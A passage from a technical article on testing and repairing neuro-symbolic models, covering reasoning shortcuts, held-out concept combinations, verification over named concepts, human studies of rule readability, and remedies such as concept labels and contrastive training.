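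| Supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, held-out pairs | Rule F1, familiar pairs | Rule F1, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The unsupervised model's score of 0.01 means that it got almost every held-out pair wrong, whereas guessing would get about half right. The subtraction shortcut predicts this result, because the model has learned to answer "odd" only when an odd digit comes first and an even one second. If training had left the answer for the reverse order to chance, some runs should have got it right. Two of the three kinds of training pair have an even sum, which may have pushed the model towards answering "even" for the reverse order, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

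Rule supervision alone did not change the labels. Training the layer to handle true digits helps little when the extractor can output something else. Concept supervision alone raised the held-out score to 0.40, still below guessing, because even with correct digits the layer had not learned how to handle combinations it had never received.

With both kinds of supervision, the model labelled the held-out pairs correctly, but its rule F1 on them was only 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. The layer must often have given the right answer for the extractor's own output and a wrong one for the annotated digits. Someone who read the rule or set the digits by hand would run into these errors, which don't show up in the model's labels. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that even this version lacks the intended semantics. The held-out pairs also all have an odd sum, so a model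 that answered "odd" for every unfamiliar pair would score perfectly. A stricter design would hold out combinations with both answers.

Leaving data out requires training a new model, so the result is more direct evidence about the training method than about a model already in use. To test a finished model, the tester has to find combinations that its training data happened to lack, and inputs that show them. For digits, the tester can simply place two images side by side, but street scenes may have to be staged or generated, and generated images may differ from real ones in other ways.

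A model with wrong concepts can still pass this test. If training includes every pair except a 3 followed by a 4, a model that reduces digits to parity will answer the missing pair correctly, because it has learned from other pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. Detecting that the digits have collapsed into odd and even requires a different task.

### Reusing the concepts under a new rule

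The tester can freeze the concept extractor, replace the inference layer with a new rule over the same concepts, and check the new answers without further training. The new rule should separate concept values that the old one treated alike. Addition does this for the parity model, which reads a 7 and a 4 as 1 and 0 and so returns 1 instead of 11. The model adds correctly for only 4 of the 100 pairs of digits, those made up of 0s and 1s. Even a sound extractor may misread some digits. If it reads 98 per cent of them correctly and its errors are independent, about 96 per cent of the sums should be right, so the tester should compare the model's accuracy with that figure.

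Marconato and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A car has to stop for pedestrians and red lights, but its extractor labels both as "red light" and never uses the label "pedestrian". The builder then puts the same extractor in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road.

| What is on the road | Model's concepts | Ordinary rule | Correct action in an emergency | Model's action in an emergency |
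|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | "Red light" | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | "Red light" | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Pedestrian and red light | "Red light" | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

The model acts correctly under the ordinary rule in every row, so even complete training data would not have revealed the confusion. In an emergency, the ambulance drives on in both situations with a pedestrian. A model that had swapped the two concepts would drive on past a pedestrian only if there was no red light, and would stop the ambulance at a red light on an empty road.

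The new rule and the code that executes it are both correct, so a programmer who checked only the rule would find nothing to fix. The explanations were already misleading before the change. When the original car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation listed a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues add that further training may spread the confusion. For example, training the model with a new rule that requires stopping at stop signs could cause the extractor to confuse those with red lights too.

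This test needs correct answers under the new rule but not annotations for each concept, so it may take less work. But it cannot check a rule that the model learned for itself, because the tester has replaced that rule. A model that reads every digit correctly but has learned "odd first, even second" would pass the addition test and still fail on the held-out pairs.

How much a failure matters depends on what people want from the model. Marconato and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts are harmless when the only goal is accurate answers that follow the rules. But the builder of the car with confused concepts cannot claim that those concepts match their names, or reuse them as if they did.

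### What a proof about "pedestrian" covers

*Formal verification* can show that a model satisfies a property for all inputs, not just for the samples tested. Software translates the model into a logical formula and checks whether any possible input violates the property. In neuro-symbolic verification, people state the property in terms of concepts, for example that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road.

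The confused model passes such a check if the property refers to its own concepts. For every image x, the property requires

"pedestrian"(x) = 1 ⇒ action(x) = stop

The model never sets "pedestrian" to 1, so no image can violate the property being proved. The proof holds even for the ambulance, which drives at people in an emergency. The proof is correct, but it is about an internal value named "pedestrian", and it applies to real pedestrians only if that value tracks them.

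*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a separate network to define the concept. In one example, a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in its front camera. Describing every position, shape and colour of a stop sign in logic would be infeasible, so the method trains a second network g to recognise stop signs and checks that the driving network f slows down on every image where g detects one. The check does not depend on f's own concepts, but it does require g to be accurate. If g misses signs half covered by snow, f can pass the check without slowing down on those images.

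The paper suggests that regulators might supply reference networks for this purpose. Manufacturers would then share one definition, and outsiders could focus their tests on one network. But any mistakes in that network would affect every proof.

A proof is still useful because it leaves less to test. Suppose "pedestrian" is 1 for 98 per cent of the pedestrians in a representative sample of annotated images. Together with the proof, this means that the car stops for at least 98 per cent of those pedestrians, and the tester can use standard statistical methods to estimate the rate for similar roads. Without the proof, the tester would also have to check the step from concept to action.

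### How far a pass extends

A single failure can refute the claim that a model's concepts and rule are what they appear to be, once the tester has ruled out harmless causes such as the half-corrected pair of digits. A pass covers only the changes that somebody tried, and Verghese and colleagues measured a case where it covered little. They trained bird classifiers with 50 named concepts and some unnamed values. One version was also trained to do well when all 50 concepts are correct. It passed the obvious test, because correcting all 50 slightly lowered its average error. The same correction made an otherwise similar version without this training worse.

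They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point. The increases were small, but a user who stops after correcting three concepts may stop at a point where the error is higher. Verghese and colleagues suggest that correcting one concept while leaving related ones alone can create a combination absent from the inference layer's training data. The 512 orders cover at most about 25,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ sets of concepts that a user could correct.

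Training can also include the same changes that the test makes. Concept embedding models, for example, are trained with some predicted concept values randomly replaced by the true ones. Parisini and colleagues report that among such models, those with more leakage may respond better to corrections, so a good response is not evidence that the concepts are free of leakage. Testers need to know which changes were used in training and should include others, such as wrong values or unusual combinations.

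Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that random orders are also a poor imitation of how people work. If radiologists will only ever correct three concepts that they can judge from a scan, the tester can try all eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts on every scan in the test set. If the model passes, the result covers every correction those users can make on those scans, but the other concepts remain untested.

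## Testing whether people can read and use the learned rules

A rule can match the running model on every input, use only accurately named concepts, and still be useless to a reader. Suppose a model has ten yes/no concepts and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are true. Written as an OR of ANDs, the form that soft logic layers print, this rule needs 512 clauses, one for each combination with an odd number of true concepts. Each clause must include all ten concepts, because a clause that left one out would also accept a combination the model rejects. The printout therefore has 5,120 conditions. At one second per condition, reading it once would take about 85 minutes, and few people would notice a wrong clause or spot the pattern.

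This printout has 100 per cent fidelity. The same rule fits into one short sentence, "yes if an odd number of concepts are true", but an OR of ANDs cannot express "an odd number" directly.

### What rule counts measure

Software can count the rules in a printout, the conditions in each, the steps from the concepts to the answer, and the distinct symbols. These counts are quick to compute and repeatable, but they can disagree about which of two rules is easier to read. Suppose the ten-concept model is allowed to invent predicates. The first predicate could record whether exactly one of concepts 1 and 2 is true, the next could combine that result with concept 3 in the same way, and so on until the ninth step gives the answer. Each step takes two clauses with two conditions each.

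| Measure | Flat OR of ANDs | Chain of nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 512 | 18 |
| Conditions per clause | 10 | 2 |
| Conditions in total | 5,120 | 36 |
| Steps from concepts to answer | 1 | 9 |
| Symbols to understand, besides the answer | 10 | 18 |

The chain is far shorter, but it is deeper and has eight extra unnamed symbols. Its readability depends mostly on whether people recognise what those symbols stand for, which none of the counts measure.

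Counts of rules and conditions also don't measure how hard each condition is to read. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (Kusters, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to learn conditions that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. On the Magic benchmark, the network reached 86 per cent accuracy with 6 rules averaging 3.3 conditions each, or about 20 conditions in total. RIPPER, an older rule learner that tests one measurement at a time, reached 82 per cent with 27 rules of 6 conditions each, or 162 in total. But if each of the network's 20 conditions combined ten measurements, a reader would have 200 weights to interpret. Kusters and colleagues consider their conditions simple enough to interpret, which is plausible for a comparison of two quantities but much less so for a weighted sum of ten.

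Two rule lists of the same length can also require different amounts of reading to explain a decision. The classifier in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) lets the user cap the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. In one of its two modes, the highest-scoring rule decides the answer, so a person can explain a decision by pointing to that rule. In the other, the classifier adds up the scores of all the rules, so the explanation may need the whole list.

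The layout of rules also affects how well people understand them. In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, whereas each rule in a decision set applies independently. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and co-workers in which people described the classes three times more accurately, and in less time, from decision sets than from decision lists.

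### Pruning until the list is short enough

Deleting rules makes the list shorter, but how much fidelity is lost depends on what the model computes. On the Adult Income data, Lal and Mithal could drop 96 per cent of their extracted rules and still match the network on 99.2 per cent of inputs. If the ten-concept model kept the same share of its clauses, it would have 22 left. When all 1,024 combinations are equally common, each deleted clause makes the list wrong on one more combination, so those 22 clauses would match the model on 52 per cent of inputs, compared with 50 per cent for an empty list that always answers "no".

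A tester can plot fidelity against the number of rules kept and mark the longest list that people can still use. If fidelity is too low at that length, the model has no readable description in that rule language. The mark is needed because a list can match the model closely and still be too long to use. The pruned list for Adult Income is nearly exact, but it still has 553 rules, more than the 512 clauses for parity.

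### Comparing people with and without the rules

In 1988 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. A neuro-symbolic model that prints its rules meets the standard for a strong learner, but calling those rules readable implies that the model is ultra-strong, which has to be tested with people.

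Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment on Michie's highest standard. They invented a chemistry problem with the same structure as the relation "grandparent" and gave it to 43 students who knew the logic-programming language Prolog. Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. They then read four rules that Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. The remaining 21 students saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33.

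The fairest estimate of the benefit is the difference between 1.76 and 4.33, because the students who scored 5.24 had already practised on similar questions. Even this difference may overstate the benefit, because reading the rules may have made students more willing to answer as well as better informed. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points, and the average of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions unanswered. We also learn little about invented predicates from this result, since four rules is the number this relation needs without an invented predicate.

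An earlier experiment in the same paper did test invented predicates. In it, 78 students saw four family relations under the neutral name p, sometimes with an extra predicate p1 that meant "parent". Half the conditions used the words "father" and "mother", and the other half used meaningless codes. The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it. The sizes below count every occurrence of a predicate or variable, which is the paper's measure of textual complexity, and the scores are averages over all students.

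| Relation | Size without p1 | Size with p1 | Students who named it correctly | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 4.2 |

The length of a definition was a poor predictor of its difficulty. The longest definition had the highest scores, and "ancestor", one of the shorter ones, had the lowest. This is probably because the definition of "ancestor" refers to itself. All students saw the relations in the same order, so practice may have helped with "great-grandparent", but it cannot explain the low scores on "ancestor".

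Inventing "parent" raised scores only for "great-grandparent", where it shortens the text most, and only among students who saw meaningless codes and had not yet tried to name the relation. Even there the evidence was weak (p = 0.09). Familiar words helped. Students who named a relation correctly scored between 1 and 2.7 points higher than those who named it wrongly, though Muggleton and colleagues note that working out the answers may have helped students find the name.

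### When explanations harm

Reading a rule can also make people worse at a task. In 2021, Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and co-workers used learned rules to teach a winning strategy for a simple two-person game, and found that the explanations could help or harm. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) write in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* that an explanation becomes counterproductive when understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, someone who can add 3 and 4 would lose time by looking up the answer in a table of 100 digit pairs.

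Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught novices merge sort, which sorts a list by combining shorter sorted lists. The novices understood more when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity. A printout of learned rules should therefore define simple invented predicates before the rules that use them.

The 2025 trial tested explanations written by language models. Participants had to find the single faulty gate in a circuit by choosing the most informative first test. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54. A logic-learning system had learned a program for this strategy with five invented predicates. Sixty-two people read language models' explanations of the program, 42 read short explanations by experts, and 40 learned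 from examples and feedback alone. All three groups then solved 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists.

The groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Among the 56 participants who did best on their first problem, the experts' explanations raised circuit scores by about one standard deviation compared with either of the other groups. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and its three groups averaged only about 19 people.

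Language models acting as judges preferred the longer, machine-written explanations and rated them above the templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. The language models dated from early 2025. Newer ones may explain better, but a high rating from another model would not show that they do.

### Naming an invented predicate

A system that invents a predicate gives it a placeholder name such as "inv" or "p1". People usually replace this with a meaningful name, but *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often impractical because it takes an expert in the subject.

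A natural name for a learned predicate can still be wrong. PHIL, a system that learns rules with probabilities, had to predict which professors advise which students. It created a predicate, r_1_1, that holds with probability 0.2 if a student and a professor have published together within a project. Gentili and colleagues suggest calling it "collaborated on". But a student and a professor who spent a year on a project without publishing have also collaborated in the ordinary sense, and the predicate is false for them. A reader who relied on the name would mispredict the system for these pairs.

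Students in the family experiment made similar mistakes. Some named the grandparent relation "grandfather", which is too narrow, and others named the ancestor relation "related", which would include cousins.

Gentili and colleagues propose using language models to name unnamed predicates, and conclude from a test on hand-written rules that the models "hold potential for this task". Predicates learned in training are harder to name because they may match no existing word, whereas the author of a hand-written rule had a meaning in mind for each predicate. A language model that reads only the rules also cannot check whether the concepts in them match their labels. If "red light" is also active for pedestrians, every name derived from it will include the same error.

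*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* shows that fluent explanations can be wrong. Its language models had to write explanations and invent intuitive names for the predicates, and experts checked the highest-rated results before the trial. For one of the three teaching tasks, several high-scoring explanations were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

When nobody can find a word that fits a hidden predicate, defining it is safer than naming it. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) compares the inputs that activate the predicate with those that do not, then searches for a formula over known features that separates them. The formula only approximates the predicate, so it needs its own fidelity test.

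A tester can check a name by showing it to one group, showing the definition to another, and asking both about the same cases. These should include cases where the name and the definition might suggest different answers, such as colleagues who never published together. If the groups disagree, the name is misleading, even if both find it natural.

When a network learns a concept that has no definition, people have to name it from examples. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people saw five images for each of two learned features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. They named each feature, then estimated how strongly it would respond to image regions. This took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 21 hours for 100 concepts. The researchers removed participants whose names for both features were missing or very vague.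 This is a reasonable way to exclude careless answers, but it could also exclude people who tried and failed to name the features, and a readability test may need to measure those failures.

### How to run the test

Participants should resemble the people who will use the rules, because programmers may understand a rule that nurses or loan officers don't. In a pilot for the family experiment, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered every question correctly. The cognitive science students tested later did not do as well.

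The tester should ask participants to predict the model's output, which researchers call *simulation*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see one input with its output and predict what happens after a change. The tester should give participants the concept values, so that a misread image does not count against the rule. The questions should include inputs that the model gets wrong. In the two-bit example, someone who guesses that the task is XOR will answer 1 for the pair (0, 1), and only someone who has understood the printed rule, "first and not second", will predict 0.

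Participants can also write their own examples. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 AI experts read descriptions of features in language models and wrote phrases that should or should not activate those features. This reveals misunderstandings that yes-or-no questions can miss, but experts' answers do not show what other readers would understand.

Using language models instead of people as participants would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation. A language model that can solve the task will often predict the output correctly without using the rule.

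A control group should see the same example inputs and outputs for the same length of time, but no rules. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar design, in which people predict an image classifier's decisions and the control group sees no explanations. Another group could read the rules with neutral symbols in place of names, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the names. If the learned rules replace rules that people wrote, a further group should read the old rules.

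**The result** is the difference between two average scores:

E = (mean score with the rules) − (mean score without them)

The tester should decide in advance the smallest gain that would make the rules worth reading, say 10 percentage points. Suppose E is 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 8. The whole interval lies below 10, so the rules have failed as an explanation for these readers, whatever their fidelity. An interval from −5 to 15 would be inconclusive, and the tester would need more participants. If the whole interval lay below 0, the rules would be making people worse at predicting the model.

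## Preventing and repairing the loss of transparency

When a model's concepts or rules fail these tests, retraining on the same data with the same objective will probably produce the same failure. The builder has to make a change that rules out the unintended solutions. Researchers developed most of the known remedies for models with hand-written rules, where only the concepts can go wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues tested these remedies on models that also learn their rules, and found that most of them helped little.

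### Remedies that add labels

*Concept labels* are the most direct remedy. Annotators record the true concepts for some training images, and training penalizes the extractor when its output differs from these labels. In the counting formula, this adds the condition α(g) = g for the labelled combinations. If every concept is labelled for every combination, only the intended extractor remains, but labelling is a lot of work. The driving dataset BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, so labelling 1,000 images takes 21,000 judgements.

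Labeling a few concepts can fail to improve transparency. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on MNIST-SumParity without the even-odd pairs and gave it concept labels for two of the ten digits. It still had a collapse of 0.80 and a concept F1 of 0.07, the same scores as a model that reduces every digit to its parity. They began with labels for 3 and 4, which a model can satisfy by calling every odd digit "3" and every even digit "4". These labels therefore don't force the model to distinguish between digits of the same parity.

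On the ordinary sum task, labels for two digits even made the learned rule worse. Rule F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.67, while concept F1 stayed at 0.99. The model with labels also fitted the answers less well, perhaps because it trained only on concepts for the first epochs, so the labels themselves may not have caused the drop in rule F1.

*Prototypes* spread a small number of labels more evenly across concept values. People annotate a few examples of each value, and the network assigns a new image to the value whose examples it most resembles in its internal representation. If the examples cover all ten digits, a model that calls every odd digit "3" will misread an annotated 5. The examples still have to be varied, because a model given only pedestrians in daylight may not recognize one at night.

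*Rule labels* provide the rule supervision described earlier by pairing true concept values with the correct answer. They need no images, since a person doesn't have to see a street to know that a car should stop when there is a pedestrian but no red light. They can determine the whole rule if they cover every combination of concept values, but they do not stop the extractor from misreading the images.

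*Extra tasks* require one extractor's symbols to work for several sets of answers. With written rules, this is equivalent to combining the rules into one stricter rule. In the two-bit XOR task, a model can swap 0 and 1 and still answer correctly. If it must also output whether both bits are 1, the swap fails because the model outputs "yes" for two zeros. A model that learns both rules can adapt the second one to the swapped names. Swapping the names is harmless in itself, but a network that processes both bits together can also adapt its rules to scrambled concepts. Extra tasks therefore help models with learned rules most when the extractor processes each object separately. In that case, adding the digit sums to MNIST-SumParity would force every digit to have its own symbol. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that collecting enough different tasks over the same concepts can be very difficult.

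### Remedies without labels

*Separate processing* applies the same extractor to one object at a time, so it cannot mix concepts from different objects. This has no drawback for digits, but in photographs a detector must first cut out the objects, and any object it misses never reaches the rules.

*Reconstruction* adds a second network that rebuilds the image from the concepts. A model that gives 3 and 5 the same symbol loses information needed to redraw them. Since the digit alone does not determine the handwriting, the second network also receives some unnamed "style" values. If concepts and style stay strictly separate, perfect reconstruction requires different concept combinations to have different codes. The separation may fail in practice, because the network can store "this is a 5" among the style values and keep using a single symbol for odd digits. Reconstruction also becomes impractical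 for large images.

*Entropy maximization* is cheaper. It rewards the model for using all its symbols equally often, with a penalty of

1 − (1/k) Σᵢ H(Cᵢ)

where k is the number of concepts and H(Cᵢ) is the entropy of concept i's average use, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model that uses two of its ten symbols equally has a scaled entropy of log 2/log 10 = 0.30, so its penalty is 0.70. If it used all ten equally, the penalty would be 0. However, it could get there by dividing the odd digits among five symbols according to slant or thickness, which would not identify a single digit.

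*Contrastive training* makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or blurring it. It rewards the model for assigning similar concepts to copies of the same image and different concepts to different images. This discourages the model from sorting everything into two groups. However, the training does not specify which differences matter, so the model may separate two styles of 7 as readily as a 7 from a 9.

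### The same remedy with written and learned rules

The two-bit XOR task is small enough to count the shortcuts that remain after each remedy. Marconato and colleagues count 15 when the rule is given and one network reads both images together, and only one when the network reads each image separately. The table extends the count to other remedies and to learned rules. For learned rules, it again ignores differences in naming.

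| Remedy | Rule given, all pairs | Rule learned, all pairs | Rule learned, (0, 1) missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one network reads both images | 15 | 160 | 376 |
| Reconstruction | 3 | 16 | 184 |
| Separate processing | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate processing and concept labels | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with rule labels for all four pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reconstruction removes most of the shortcuts in the first two columns because it prevents merging. It leaves the one-to-one scramblings, and a learned rule can work with more of those than a written rule can. Separate processing is the strongest remedy here that needs no labels, but this task has only two values per image. With ten digits, separate processing still allows the model to merge digits of the same parity.

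In the last column, concept labels still leave the rule "first and not second", which only rule labels remove.

### What happened in training

Bortolotti and colleagues applied the remedies to a bottleneck model on MNIST-SumParity while gradually increasing the number of digits with concept labels. The model always processed digits separately, so the experiment tests what the other remedies add to that.

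| Remedy | Effect on concepts | Effect on the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| More concept labels | Better | Better |
| Reconstruction | No benefit | No benefit |
| Entropy maximization | No benefit | No benefit |
| Contrastive training | Less collapse, but no better match with the digits | No benefit |
| All three together | Less collapse, but no better match with the digits | No benefit |
| Rule labels | Ineffective | Ineffective |

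Collapse fell in the contrastive experiment, but the concept score did not improve. The additional symbols, like SENN's, must therefore have divided the images by something other than digit.

Entropy helped on the sum task, but on MNIST-SumParity concept F1 was 0.09 with it and 0.08 without it. This is probably because the sums already determine the digits, so entropy only has to help training reach that solution. Parity allows many solutions, and encouraging the model to use more symbols does not select the right one.

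Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that rule labels failed because the task has shortcuts even when the model knows the rule. A further obstacle on CLEVR was that they could supply rule labels for at most 500 of its roughly 86 million combinations, and the learned rule did not generalize to the rest.

The experiment covers one kind of model, and for CLEVR the researchers tested only the contrastive remedy, which had performed best on digits. They also kept the models with the best label scores, which do not measure concept quality, so this choice may have favoured weak settings of the remedies. The negative results therefore do not rule out that reconstruction or entropy can help, but a builder cannot assume that a remedy that works for written rules will also work for learned ones. The researchers also cite concurrent work by Goyal and co-workers, which proves that, under its own assumptions,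 a bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts. This suggests that restricting the rule may be more productive than adjusting the concepts.

### Correct concepts and a wrong rule

Adding more concept labels cannot guarantee that the inference layer uses the right concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues note that if two true concepts nearly always occur together, the layer may use either one, whatever the true rule is.

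In the earlier dashcam example, pedestrians and marked crossings always appear together, so even perfect labels contain only two combinations, "both" and "neither". Four rules fit these labels: stop for a pedestrian, stop for a crossing, stop if either is present, and stop only if both are. Annotating another 10,000 such images would not rule out any of them. A few exceptions may not help much either. If one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian away from a crossing, a model that relies on crossings loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

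Two rule labels would resolve the ambiguity, one for a pedestrian without a crossing and one for a crossing without a pedestrian. They have to come from outside the dataset, because the existing annotations cover only "both" and "neither". Even the right labels do not guarantee that the layer is sound, as the test on held-out digit pairs showed.

### Adding rules

When people write the rules, they can make them more specific. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) combines this with a different way of connecting the network to the logic. The method stores the rules in a matrix where each column represents a statement, such as "the images show a 2 and a 3", or its negation. A broken constraint makes an extra "violation" statement true, and training pushes that statement back towards false. This links the error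 directly to the network output responsible for it.

One of their tests hides all labels for the digit 6 and supplies the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a turned image as a 9. A network trained with the Semantic Loss did this for every turned image and recognized none of the sixes. The matrix method recognized 92.3 per cent of them, but only 42.4 per cent on a second set of handwritten digits. An older system, DeepStochLog, did better on both sets.

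Their other test uses only the digits 0 to 4. It starts with the four equations described earlier (for 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), which also fit two wrong readings. The researchers then add equations and images that illustrate them. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly. NeurASP is a system that trains a network through a logic solver.

| Method | Four equations | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
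|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores of about 41 per cent are what a shortcut would produce, because both wrong readings get only 0 and 1 right, and those two digits make up 41 per cent of the images of 0 to 4 in the standard MNIST test set. Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 determines the reading of 2, which then determines 3 and 4, so only the intended reading remains. Several methods still failed to find it. Removing every shortcut from a task is not enough for a model to learn the intended reading if training never reaches a good fit.

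Takemura and Inoue attribute the differences to whether a method ties each network output to a definite statement. The evidence is mixed. They acknowledge that NeurASP also ties outputs to statements but did not learn to recognise sixes in the other test. DeepProbLog's 0.2 per cent cannot come from a shortcut, because any model that fits the four equations must read 0 and 1 correctly. It probably reflects failed training or a set-up problem.

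All these rules were written in advance, and the same equations constrain a model less if it learns its own addition table. Under a written rule, 0 + 2 = 2 would have completed the repair, but a model that learns its table can still use symbol a for both 0 and 3, b for both 1 and 4, and c for 2. The five equations so far then fill five different cells of its table, (a, a), (a, b), (a, c), (c, a) and (c, b), and every answer is right. The last two equations rule this out, because adding 0 to each digit now gives five different answers. The digits are then determined up to renaming, but the seven equations fill only 7 of the table's 25 cells, so most of the addition rule remains unlearned.

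### Taking symbols from a foundation model

Another response is to stop learning symbols from the task. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* proposes prompting a foundation model to name what is in the input, then passing its answer to an ordinary program. The words in that answer already have a meaning before the task begins, as "rubber" did in the earlier example. The approach also avoids training a network for each task.

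The researchers compared the best prompted system with the best trained one on five tasks. The last column shows how often the trained system's symbols were correct on inputs that it answered correctly and the prompted system did not.

| Task | More accurate approach | Correct symbols behind the trained system's extra answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | Training, by 11 points | – |
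| Handwritten formulas | Training, by 25 points | – |
| Family relations in a text | Prompting, by 39 points | 0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | Training, by 31 points | 16% |
| Questions about CLEVR scenes | Prompting, by 15 points | 14% |

The trained system was more accurate than the prompted one on three tasks, but where the researchers could check, its extra correct answers rarely came from correct symbols. In one text, it reached the right answer by inventing a relation, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. The prompted system had extracted the relations correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because it selects cases in which the prompted system failed. If the prompted system had the right symbols and failed because of the program, the trained system could succeed only with wrong symbols.

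A related problem arises in the leaf task, where the program identifies a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture, which a photograph may not show clearly. Among the cases that only the trained system got right, people judged its description of the edge wrong in 59 per cent and of the shape wrong in 60 per cent. They hardly agreed about texture. No extractor can reliably recover a concept that people cannot see in the image, so a builder who still insists on correct answers encourages the extractor to invent symbols.

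Foundation models also make mistakes. In a CLEVR scene, Google's Gemini judged a small cube to be large, which changed the answer. The models in the study, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones may well close some of the gap in accuracy. But a more accurate model can still use a word differently from the people who read the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that training a bottleneck on a foundation model's labels may pass on the model's biases and create new joint shortcuts. In the cartoon-robot benchmark described earlier, bottleneck models trained on automatic labels also relied more on information hidden in their concept scores.

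Prompting is therefore a reasonable source of symbols when ordinary words describe what the task needs and people check a sample of the results. It is of little use for distinctions that nobody has named. It also doesn't find the rule. People supplied the programs in this study, and the researchers regard inferring both the symbols and the program automatically as the main unsolved problem.

### Models that keep learning

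A repaired model can lose its concepts again when it trains on a new task. Suppose a model has learned all ten digits from sums and then trains only on MNIST-SumParity. The new task doesn't penalize it for giving 3 and 5 the same symbol. If it does, the printed addition table may not change, but its entries no longer apply to the same images, and the model starts to get old sums wrong.

*Concept rehearsal*, which Emanuele Marconato and co-workers proposed in 2023, addresses this drift. The builder stores some images from earlier tasks with the concept probabilities the model gave them. Later training penalizes the model if its concepts for those images change. Replaying only the old answers would be less effective, since a model can preserve many answers while changing the concepts behind them.

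Rehearsal preserves whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. If "red light" already covers pedestrians, rehearsing the stored probabilities will preserve that error. The builder therefore needs to check the concepts, and correct them with labels if necessary, before storing their probabilities. When the rule is learned too, its table can also drift, so the builder should also store examples of the rule or freeze the cells that people have checked.

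Systems that act over a series of steps may learn an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. An agent that must fetch a key and then open a door needs three states (no key, key and finished), but a learned automaton may contain many more. Standard minimization merges states that no future sequence of symbols can distinguish, and the builder can also merge symbols that always lead to the same next state. For example, if the network uses separate symbols for a key seen from the left and from the right, they become one symbol. The automaton is then easier to read and behaves as before. But if the task never distinguishes a gem from an empty floor, those symbols merge too. Shrinking the automaton therefore makes it more readable but doesn't improve grounding, and entropy maximization would push the model the opposite way, toward using more symbols.

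### Spending a limited labelling budget

Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that need little annotation. A builder with few labels should therefore start by processing objects separately and counting the unintended solutions that remain, since these steps take the least work. The count shows whether the concepts or the rule is ambiguous, and the two need different labels.

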